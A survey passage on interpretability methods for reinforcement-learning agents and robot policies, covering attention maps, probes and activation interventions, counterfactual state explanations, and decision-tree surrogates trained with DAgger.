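In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added an attention module to a standard network that has no recurrent memory and sees only the last few frames. They trained it with PPO on six games. The "free lunch" is that the module does not reduce performance. In Breakout, agents with it scored 624 on average and agents without it 618. However, each location in the network's last convolutional layer covers 36 × 36 pixels of an 84 × 84 image, so the maps are very coarse.

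A second version, with much smaller patches, produced crisp maps but worse agents. In the shooting game BeamRider, it scored 866, compared with 6,949 for the standard network. Nikulin and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in performance to summing the values over all locations, which was necessary to fit this version in memory.

Another weakness of the coarse version is that a location's brightness in its map partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale. This version passes each location to the next layer through separate connections instead of adding the locations up, and its attention weights don't have to sum to 1. A network with half as much attention on one location and connections from there twice as strong would choose exactly the same actions but produce a different map.

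### The dispute over attention in language models

The best-known argument about whether attention explains predictions concerns networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that classify documents, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

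"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights in text-processing networks agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. The paper compared the ranking of words by attention with their ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which measures the correlation between rankings. The average for each dataset and class was between 0.08 and 0.47. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one gave similarly weak agreement with attention. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged often found them. In one negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste". When the attention was moved to "was" and other words, the output was still 0.01, meaning strongly negative.

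Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each document, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The weights and the other layers are trained together, so replacing the weights destroys the connection the test is meant to examine. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

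One of the tests Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed replaces learned attention with equal weights for every word and retrains the network. On AG News articles, the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, hardly changed, going from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task didn't need learned attention. On detecting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets because attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it.

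In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original network's attention weights to a simpler network that looks at each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. These networks' weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, and in three of the four tasks they helped the simpler network much less than the original weights did. On the fourth, classifying types of anaemia, they helped as much as the original weights.

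Wiegreffe and Pinter show that learned attention weights are often not arbitrary, because they carry information about which words matter for the task. That doesn't mean the weights determined a particular prediction, and someone explaining an agent's action usually wants to know whether they determined that action.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give one reason attention weights can mislead. In a recurrent network, the internal state at each word also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the attention weight on that state does not reflect that word alone. Consistent with this, Jain and Wallace found that the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in simpler networks that process each word separately before attention. In Mott and colleagues' agents, the layers before attention similarly mix information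 from different locations.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent study of language models, gives another reason for caution. It compares cases where a model obeys an instruction not to use a word with cases where it uses the word anyway. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received similar average attention in failures (0.011) and successes (0.012). The paper describes attention as a routing signal that shows where information can flow from, but not whether the model uses it.

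All of this evidence comes from language models, and the results could differ for agents. But the test with equal weights has a close counterpart in the Atari work. If the attention in Nikulin and colleagues' coarse version is the same everywhere, the network is equivalent to the standard one, which played about as well in most of the games. Their agents may therefore not need the attention shown in the maps people would read. Mott and colleagues' agents are more likely to need theirs. When the queries could no longer depend on the agent's memory, performance fell in six of seven games, and the median score dropped from 541% of human level to 275%.

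### Comparisons with human gaze

An agent's saliency map may seem more trustworthy if it highlights the same things that expert players look at. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how closely the maps of PPO agents matched human attention maps in six Atari games. The agents had no attention module, so the paper used perturbation saliency from the blur method as their "attention". The human maps came from a network trained on eye-tracking data to predict where experts would look.

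The correlation between the agents' maps and the human gaze maps was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it (1 would be perfect agreement). The untrained networks already agreed with people to some extent because they responded to conspicuous shapes and colours. During training, similarity to human gaze rose with the game score, and the average correlation between the two was 0.813. Guo and colleagues conclude that similarity reliably predicts performance. This is weak evidence that looking at the right things caused the better play, because almost anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with the score.

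Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Agents with a factor of 0.9 had the most human-like maps. In Breakout, the map of an agent with a factor of 0.9999 highlighted the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. They explain that people can remember such information and only check it occasionally. The maps differ here because people and agents differ, so a more human-like map would have been less accurate.

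Comparing maps with human gaze tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful, because an agent may rely on something that people don't look at. For the Pong agents that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, a false map that highlighted only the ball would probably match human gaze better than a true one that highlighted the paddle.

Nikulin and colleagues compared attention maps from five network designs with recorded eye movements and found that no design was clearly the closest match. They write that all the models did better than random, but some of their figures are below chance. On one measure where chance is 0.5, their coarse version scored 0.453 in Seaquest. Closer agreement with gaze also didn't mean better play. In Breakout, the coarse version had the highest average game score of the five but the lowest agreement with gaze on two of the three measures.

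### Attention in robot policies

Vision-language-action models, which control many current robots, contain many layers of attention. *GRAF-VLA* tests whether raw attention weights identify the parts of the image that the robot needs. To make its own maps, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and keeps the positive results. For the lander with the camera, the gradients would be 0.1 for the pad and 5 for the boulder, so the products equal the contributions of 0.09 and 0.5. The full method then combines these scores across layers and across the repeated steps in which the model refines its action.

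The policy in these tests was Evo-1. The paper gives no details of how Evo-1 learned its tasks, but models of this kind normally learn by imitating demonstrations, not by RL. In the closed-loop version of the test, the program removes the highest-ranked image patches, or keeps only those, and the robot carries out the resulting actions. The program ranks the patches again each time the robot gets a new image of the scene. A control condition removes or keeps the same number of patches at random. Any damage to the image can cause a failure, so only the difference from the control is evidence about the ranking. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on two sets of simulated tasks.

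| Tasks and test | Random patches | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

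Raw attention carries information, since removing the patches it ranks highest did far more damage than removing random ones. But the choice of layers matters a lot. On Meta-World, keeping the patches ranked highest by attention over all layers was worse than keeping random patches. Adding gradients helped greatly on Meta-World, but on LIBERO raw attention from the early layers did better when few patches were removed or kept.

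The comparison somewhat favours GRAF-VLA, because its developers tuned its settings on the same kind of test, with different random seeds, but left the attention baseline at its published settings. The random control also matches only the number of patches. Highly ranked patches tend to cover whole objects, while random ones may leave parts of every object visible, which could explain some of the gap.

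GRAF-VLA's advantage on Meta-World appeared only when the robot acted on the damaged images. When the test measured only the immediate change in the planned action, raw attention did slightly better in seven of eight comparisons. A ranking of methods based on single decisions may therefore not hold over a whole task. IMPACT-VLA's closed-loop tests also support this.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared attention with an intervention on π0.5, another vision-language-action model. They had fine-tuned it on 3,600 demonstrations, so this policy also learned by imitation. Their method blurs random sets of image patches and records the squared change in the action. A patch's score is the average change across the sets that included it. One map took about 5 seconds with 100 random sets, while attention weights come with a single run of 0.08 seconds.

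To test the maps, they altered the background of the image in three ways and checked whether larger changes in the map went with larger changes in the action. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.78 for their method and between 0.49 and 0.64 for attention. Their method has an advantage in this test because it calculates its scores from changes in the action. The attention maps still followed the policy's behaviour to some extent.

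They then measured what share of the most important patches lay in parts of the scene irrelevant to the task, such as walls and shadows. Across 41 tasks and five random seeds, this share correlated at −0.77 with the success rate, so the policy failed more often on tasks where it relied more on the background. This could help predict failures, but 18 of the tasks came from training and 23 were new, and unfamiliarity could both scatter the importance scores and cause failures. The correlation is also the strongest of five that they calculated with different cut-offs. The success rates came from complete attempts, but the importance scores came from single decisions on recorded images. The robot never acted on the blurred images, so the study doesn't show that reliance on the background caused the failures.

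### What a probe can find

Attention weights show where a network takes information from, but not what that information is. Researchers can test for specific information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact, such as the lander's tilt, from the network's activations. A linear probe predicts the fact from a weighted sum of the activations. If its predictions are accurate on new data, the activations contain that information in a simple form.

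The network need not use that information, however. Suppose a hidden layer of the lander's network has two units, h₁ for sideways speed and h₂ for tilt, and the next layer computes

thruster = 2h₁ + 0h₂

A probe can read the tilt perfectly from h₂, but the tilt has no effect on the thruster. Even without h₂, a probe could estimate the tilt from h₁, because a tilted craft usually drifts. Researchers can find out whether the network uses the information only by changing the activations and checking whether the action changes.

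Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned by RL and has no explicit model of how the game works, but it plays as if it planned ahead. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it actually plans.

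The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both depend on the agent's future behaviour, so they can't be seen on the current board.

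The probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself. This control checks whether a probe could work out the agent's route by itself instead of reading it from the network. The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as they would if the agent were improving a plan.

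### Changing the activations

Next, they tried to change the plan. A linear probe has a list of 32 numbers, w, for each possible answer, such as "the agent will enter from the left" or "never". Adding this list to a square's activations, g, pushes them towards that answer:

g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the numbers for "never" to squares on the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar size. The table gives average success rates over 200 levels of each type.

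| What the intervention redirects | Layer | Numbers from trained probes | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random numbers often worked too, though their success varied widely from one set to another, so simply disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the long way round. But the numbers from the trained probes worked much better in every layer, which is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes found. The result is also closed-loop, since the agent played each level to the end, and it concerns future steps that a saliency map of the current board could not show.

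It is less certain that the agent fully meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. The interventions support the claim that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them comes mainly from examples in which the arrows first show a bad route and then switch to a better one. The main results also come from one agent in one puzzle, though Bush and colleagues report similar signs in a second type of network and a second game.

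In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) applied probes and interventions to five vision-language-action models fine-tuned on demonstrations, so this is again evidence about imitation learning. They gave the models correct, empty and altered instructions. Linear probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in every model.

The models' behaviour often did not reflect the negation that the probe detected. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% when they told it to do the task. A probe may recognise a negative instruction just from the word "not", so its success doesn't show that the model understood the instruction and disregarded it. Either way, someone relying on the probe alone would have expected the robot to respond to the negation.

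Whether a model uses its instruction also depends on the task. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of attempts on a set of tasks where the scene makes the goal clear. On another set, where the scene leaves the goal open, its success fell from 98% to 12%. Other models needed the instruction even on the first set, where π0.5's success fell from 91% to 32% without it and SmolVLA's fell from 89% to zero. Probes detected the type of instruction in all these models, so the probe results did not predict these differences.

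In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a robot's activations while it did task A, then used them to completely replace the network's activations, step by step, while it was looking at the scene for task B. With π0.5, the resulting actions were closer to task A's than to task B's in 99.6% of cases, excluding near-ties. The figures were only 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for another model, GR00T N1.5. Random changes of the same size had no systematic effect.

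They repeated this with π0.5 on a real robot arm. Copied activations made the arm do the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 attempts for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the two tasks were swapped. The arm never did this without the copied activations. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even if there was nothing there to grasp.

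Grant and colleagues conclude that the models carry out movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this is why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion. They copied all the activations for the planned actions in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does for another model in the paper, these are the last two layers, and the network has almost nothing left to calculate from the new scene. Copying the activations is then close to replaying the recorded movements. Without the copied activations, the same robot reached for the object in its new position, so it used what it saw.

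Bush and colleagues' intervention is more informative because they changed only a few squares and left the agent to work out the rest of its route. Grant and colleagues came closer to this in another experiment, where they gave the models no instruction and edited only the activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of the five models, these edits restored the choice of the right goal, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. This shows that those activations can determine the goal.

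An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Depending on the model, removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the feature-task combinations they tried. They suggest that the models store the same information in several features, so the others can compensate when one is removed. An agent may therefore act partly on a feature even if removing that feature alone changes nothing.

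## Can a changed state show why the agent acted as it did?

The interventions on Sokoban agents and robots changed numbers inside a network, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a change in the agent's situation that would have changed its action. For the lander, it might be "the agent fired the main engine, but it would have done nothing if the craft had been falling at one metre per second."

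A counterfactual state, s′, is a changed version of a state s in which the agent would take a different action, a′. The usual objective is to

minimise d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′ and s′ being realistic

where π is the policy and d measures how much the two states differ. The change should be small so that it contains only what matters to the decision. The state should be realistic so that it is not an off-distribution input. Researchers have rarely used this idea in RL: Saulières found only five methods based on counterfactual states among more than 250 works.

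A researcher can edit the state by hand, as Atrey and colleagues did when they moved the tunnel in Breakout, but this only tests a hunch someone already has. An optimiser can search for the change automatically, which works well when the state is a few sensor readings. With images, it tends to find faint patterns of pixels that flip the action but mean nothing to a person. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tried one such optimiser on Atari frames, and it returned either the original image or one covered in "snow". They therefore trained a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data, to draw the changed state.

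### A rule with more than one answer

Suppose a delivery truck refuels at a pump whenever

fuel < distance + 2

where distance is what remains of the trip. At fuel 5 and distance 4 it refuels, because 5 is less than 6. It would drive on if the fuel were 6, and also if the distance were 3. Both changes are one unit, so there are two smallest changes. A user who sees only the first might conclude that the truck watches its fuel gauge and ignores the distance.

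The answer also depends on how d measures closeness. If fractions are possible and d is straight-line distance, the closest state has fuel 5.5 and distance 3.5, which changes both readings and is only 0.71 away. Recording fuel in litres, at ten litres to the unit, makes the change in fuel 10 while the change in distance stays at 1, so changing the distance now looks like the smaller change.

The truck may also never reach either state. Suppose every trip is 10 units long, starts with 11 units of fuel and passes a single pump 4 units before the end. The truck burns one unit of fuel per unit of distance, so it always arrives at the pump with 5, and refuelling fills the tank to 20. No trip includes fuel 6 at distance 4, or fuel 5 at distance 3. Both counterfactuals are still true of the written rule, but if the policy were a neural network trained on these trips, both states would be off-distribution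 inputs.

### Drawing the changed state

Olson and colleagues' method uses an encoder to compress a frame into 16 numbers. A second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. A generator then rebuilds the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. The generator therefore has to get the action-related parts of the frame from the probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the frame.

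To choose the new probabilities, the method takes the values of the agent's last hidden layer, maps them into a more compact space, and moves to a nearby point where the agent's output layer would give a′ the highest probability. The generator draws a frame from the result. So the method ensures that the changed hidden values lead to a′, but the agent might still choose a different action when it receives the finished image.

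The method generated frames for agents playing Q*bert, Seaquest, Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. Thirty people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. Some generated frames had obvious errors. Small objects such as bullets sometimes vanished, and one Seaquest frame contained two submarines, although the generator had never seen two in one frame during training.

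In a second study, people had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty because it couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of 30 people chose correctly, and after seeing the generated frames, 27 did. Eighteen could also name the fault, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's frames. Another 30 people saw real frames instead, each the most similar recorded frame in which the agent acted differently. Their correct answers fell from 19 to 14. Many of these frames, though real, were confusing because they differed from the original in so many ways. One weakness of the study is that Olson and colleagues changed a training setting for the faulty agent to make the changes in its frames more visible, so the fault was not the only difference between the two sets of images.

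*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique for turning pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It treats states in which the agent goes left as one kind of picture and states in which it goes right as another, and trains a generator to translate between them. The training favours images that look like real frames, that a second network assigns to the new action, and that can be translated back into the original. The method needs only recorded states and actions. But the second network only imitates the agent, so here too the images aren't tested on the agent itself during training.

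Validity is the share of generated states in which the agent takes the requested action. Huber and colleagues measured it by running the agents on the generated images. Their method scored 46% to 59% for three Ms. Pac-Man agents, and 53% and 70% for two Space Invaders agents. The older method scored 20% to 28% on Ms. Pac-Man and 17% to 18% on Space Invaders, little better than chance. The agents had five actions in the first game and six in the second, so a generator that ignored the request would match it about 20% and 17% of the time.

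The new method also changed less of the image, leaving 45% to 73% of the pixel values in Ms. Pac-Man untouched, compared with about a third for the earlier method. However, it generates only one frame, and the agents need four. Huber and colleagues tested each image by repeating it four times, which gave the agent a scene with no motion.

In the study, people saw counterfactual images and had to identify what each of the three Ms. Pac-Man agents prioritized. Their average score was 1.65 out of 3, against 0.80 without counterfactuals. If the images were typical, roughly half would not have led the agent to take the action written above them. The higher score is therefore evidence that the images helped people, but not that each image was a true explanation.

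### Adding a saliency map

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four frames and use the agent itself during training to check the action. They also give the generator a saliency map, m, with values between 0 and 1, and penalise it for changing pixels that the map marks as unimportant:

penalty = Σ |s − s′| × (1 − m)

They tested three agents in each of two driving simulations and three Atari games. The table shows their results for the DQN agents as percentages. Olson and colleagues' method could not learn the roundabout task.

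| Task | Validity, Olson | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, SAFE-RL | Pixels changed, Olson | Pixels changed, GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed, SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99.8 | 73.9 | 100 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 57.9 |
| Roundabout | – | 81.7 | 100 | – | 100 | 48.5 |
| Pong | 91.8 | 66.3 | 94.3 | 95.6 | 56.8 | 55.9 |
| Space Invaders | 100 | 29.6 | 46.0 | 53.1 | 23.9 | 19.8 |
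| Ms. Pac-Man | 100 | 37.0 | 41.6 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 55.7 |

SAFE-RL almost always succeeds on the highway but fails more than half the time in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Besides the penalty, its training adds a second new term, which makes the generator predict the saliency map of its own output. When Samadi and colleagues removed both, validity on the highway fell from 100% to 77%. The penalty mainly kept the changes small, and the second term mainly raised validity.

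Olson and colleagues' method does far better here than in the GANterfactual-RL tests. Samadi and colleagues tested different agents and retuned its settings, so a validity score applies to one trained generator, not to a method in general. Its perfect scores in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man also mean little, because the generator had learned to produce the same scenes repeatedly. A scene that makes the agent move left will do so every time, but it can't explain why the agent moved right in some other state. For the PPO agent in Space Invaders, these repeated scenes even scored much better than SAFE-RL's on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (0.18 against 7.13, where lower is better).

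If the saliency map misses something the agent relies on, the penalty discourages the generator from changing it, so the counterfactual misses it too. SAFE-RL also computes the map from the state alone, so the generator receives the same map whichever action the user asks about.

### Why a flip may not reveal the reason

If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, running it on the changed state s′ shows whether the action changes. Few other explanations can be checked so simply, and anyone who shows people generated states should first run this check and discard those that don't change the action. Even when the action does change, the cause can be irrelevant.

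A changed state can mislead when the agent was already almost indifferent between actions. In one highway scene, Samadi and colleagues asked what would make a DQN agent keep its speed instead of accelerating. The car was already at top speed and the agent rated the two actions equally, so almost any change to the scene could have changed its choice. The generator put a car in the right-hand lane, and a viewer could easily mistake that car for the reason.

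The change may also include more than was needed to alter the agent's action. To make the same agent slow down, the generator surrounded its car with vehicles in every lane. Samadi and colleagues concluded that the policy was rational because it required reasonable changes. All these vehicles together were enough to slow the agent, but a single one in front might have been enough too. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the policy each time would show which of them the new action depends on.

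Requiring the changed state to be realistic makes it harder to tell which feature the agent used. For the lander that reacts to sideways speed and ignores tilt, a generator trained on its flights would learn to change both together, since a tilted craft that isn't drifting would be unrealistic. The resulting state would flip the action, but the user still couldn't tell which of the two mattered. The Pong agents that use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball pose the same problem, because a realistic image keeps the paddle and the ball at the same height.

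### States the agent could have reached

A state can look realistic even if the agent couldn't have reached it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that crashes into the vehicle ahead. The car would have avoided the crash in either the left or the right lane, but another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so it could only have moved right. The picture of the crash alone doesn't show this.

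Gajcin and Dusparic's earlier method, *RACCER* (2023), looks for sequences of actions that lead from the present state to one where the agent would choose a′. It adds up three penalties: the number of actions, how unlikely the agent is to take them, and how often random events spoil the result. The second penalty matters because a sequence the agent would never follow misrepresents its behavior. If an agent always picks up the blue key, it's misleading to explain that it would have gone to the door after picking up the red one. This penalty is a rough measure, though, because it converts Q-values into probabilities, while the DQN agent they tested normally just takes the action with the highest Q-value.

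RACCER was compared with GANterfactual-RL on two small gridworlds. Almost none of GANterfactual-RL's states appeared in a tree of states that the agent could reach within 20 actions. Only 58% of its states in one gridworld and 46% in the other made the agent take the requested action. All of RACCER's did, because it discards those that don't. However, RACCER found no suitable state in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, often because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. The comparison is a little unfair to GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images.

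In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) repeated the comparison on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The agent receives 38 readings and decides how many bikes to move and between which stations.

| Method | Plausible states | Readings changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | under 1 ms, after many hours of training |
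| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 s |
| RACCER-Advance (future actions) | 100% | 57% | 35 s |
| RACCER-Rewind (past actions) | 100% | 59% | 71 s |

Every state that RACCER finds is possible, since the simulator produced it. But even the best version changes about 12 of the 38 readings, because moving bikes and letting time pass affects many things at once. A reachable state may therefore be a poor guide to which reading caused the decision. A search through future actions also shows what would have to happen next for the agent to choose a different action, which is slightly different from why it acted as it did.

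When a policy is stochastic, meaning that it draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities, an explanation has to define what counts as a flip. If the truck refuels with a probability of 0.51 in one state and 0.49 in another, its most likely action changes even though it behaves almost identically. One run on the changed state cannot show whether the probabilities have changed. The explanation should therefore give the probabilities before and after the change.

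### Changing earlier actions

To find out how a crash could have been avoided, an engineer needs to change the agent's earlier actions rather than its current state. ACTER takes the last k actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that avoids the failure, preferring few, small and recent changes. It replays the episode using each candidate sequence with the same random events, such as the weather or the behaviour of other drivers, then tries the sequence under other random events to see how often it still works. A sequence that works only under the original events would have prevented this crash but is a poor guide to preventing others.

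The first test requires knowing what would have happened. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) explains that the transition probabilities of a Markov decision process don't determine this. Suppose treatments A and B each cure half of all patients, and a patient who received A was not cured. These cure rates are consistent with both treatments working on the same half of patients, in which case B would have failed too, and with them working on opposite halves, in which case B would have cured the patient.

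Tsirtsis and colleagues choose between such stories by assuming the Gumbel-Max causal model. Under it, the outcome stays the same unless the new action makes that outcome less likely relative to the others. B doesn't, so under this model B would have failed. Their algorithm then finds the best alternative sequence that differs from the real one in at most k actions. The sequence is optimal only if the assumption holds, and data on which treatments led to which outcomes can't confirm it. Researchers can avoid this problem with a simulator if they can replay its random events exactly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this approach for continuous actions.

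### Following a change through a whole task

*IMPACT-VLA* doesn't look for a smallest change. It removes information from a robot during part of a task and lets the robot carry on, to find out which information the task needed and when. The robot's policy, OpenVLA-OFT, learned from demonstrations. For each of 30 simulated tasks, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Record one successful attempt and divide it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements change.
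2. Treat each of the four inputs in each phase as a separate block. The inputs are a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's sense of its own position, and the instruction.
3. Replace some blocks, using an average image or position, or an empty instruction, and run the whole task again from the same start. The remaining inputs come from the new situation, not from the recording.
4. Estimate each block's Shapley value for success by adding the blocks back in 128 random orders.

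In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between phases. On one set of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the sense of position mattered most later. A single score per input would hide these changes. The resulting ranking did better than one based on the immediate change in the robot's action. A simpler ranking, made by removing one block at a time and rerunning the task, scored 0.78 for lost success, which is not clearly worse than the 0.81 for the resulting ranking.

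The paper also reports that some later blocks became 3.3 times as valuable when an earlier block was missing, with their average contribution to success rising from 0.025 to 0.082. But the researchers had selected these pairs of blocks for having a negative interaction, meaning that the later block helps more when the earlier one is absent, so the selection itself guaranteed some increase. In a fairer test, with new runs on 38 of the strongest pairs, the interaction was still negative on average (−0.066), though individual pairs were less consistent. So the robot can sometimes use later information to make up for lost earlier information.

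Among these pairs, the robot's hand strayed from the recorded path by an average of 2.4 cm at first and 10.5 cm later. In 62.5% of the cases that qualified for this analysis, the later input helped rescue the task without bringing the hand back to that path. An engineer who compared only the movements would have counted these cases as failures to recover.

### Counterfactuals and the four difficulties

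Counterfactual states largely avoid the problem of representing missing inputs. For example, raising the truck's fuel from 5 to 6 leaves no missing value to fill in. *IMPACT-VLA* removes inputs, so it needs substitutes. Its rankings of the blocks still agreed fairly well when grey images, blurring or noise replaced the averages, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

The *explanatory target* is unusually clear because the user names both the action the agent took and the alternative. ACTER and the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues explain outcomes rather than actions. The agent's prediction of its return has received less attention as a target, and Olson and colleagues mention it only as something they would like to try.

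Inputs that depend on each other remain the hardest problem. SHAP divides the credit between them by a fixed formula, whereas a counterfactual state changes some of them, and the user can't tell whether a different change would have worked too. Showing several counterfactuals would help in the truck example, where one that changes fuel to 6 and another that changes distance to 3 together show that both readings matter. But all four methods in the bike-sharing test produced only one counterfactual per state.

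A changed state explains one decision but doesn't show its effects over time. Replaying changed actions or inputs to the end of the task does show them, but this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and the result can depend on the recorded attempt. *IMPACT-VLA* used one successful attempt per task, so its phases may not fit an attempt that goes wrong from the start.

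## Can a simpler model stand in for the policy?

A counterfactual state explains a single decision. To describe a whole policy, researchers often train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy and that people read instead. LIME also uses simple models, but it fits a new one around each decision. A surrogate for the whole policy has to choose an action in any state, so researchers can let it control the agent and observe what happens.

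Most surrogates are decision trees. A tree for the lander might check whether the craft is falling faster than two metres per second, then whether it is below ten metres, and so on down to a leaf that names an action. The tree learns from complete states, so it needs no substitutes for missing readings.

### Fitting a tree to a policy

The simplest approach is to record the states the policy visits, label each with the policy's action, and fit a decision tree with a standard algorithm such as CART, which finds the splits that best separate the actions. But when the tree chooses the actions, its mistakes lead to states that the recordings don't cover.

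DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) adds those states to the data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it for imitating any expert, and here the expert is the original policy:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree control the agent and record the states it reaches.
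3. Label each of those states with the action the original policy would take there.
4. Fit a new tree to all the data collected so far, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

Step 3 requires access to the policy itself, not just recordings of it. Some of these states may also be off-distribution for the original policy, which makes its labels for them less meaningful.

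### How small errors add up

Suppose a tree agrees with the lander's policy on 99% of steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the policy for a whole 100-step flight is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 95% chance would require 99.95% agreement per step. Real errors aren't independent, and many are harmless, so these figures don't measure how often the tree lands safely.

Ross and colleagues give a guarantee for the total cost of a flight, J, when each of its T steps costs between 0 and 1. If the tree disagrees with the original policy in a fraction ε of the states that the original visits, then

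J(tree) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

One factor of T appears because the tree has T chances to make a mistake, and the other because a single mistake can spoil every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 100, the maximum for any flight, so the guarantee is useless.

The outcome isn't always that bad. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, with an error rate of ε when the previous item is correct. When the model has to work from its own predictions instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for ε = 0.01. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, there would be only one.

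If the states that the tree visits are relabelled, the bound on the extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the tree's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original policy takes over afterwards. If the original policy can recover from any wrong burn at a cost of 3, the main term is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3. But a wrong burn just above the ground may be impossible to correct, in which case u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

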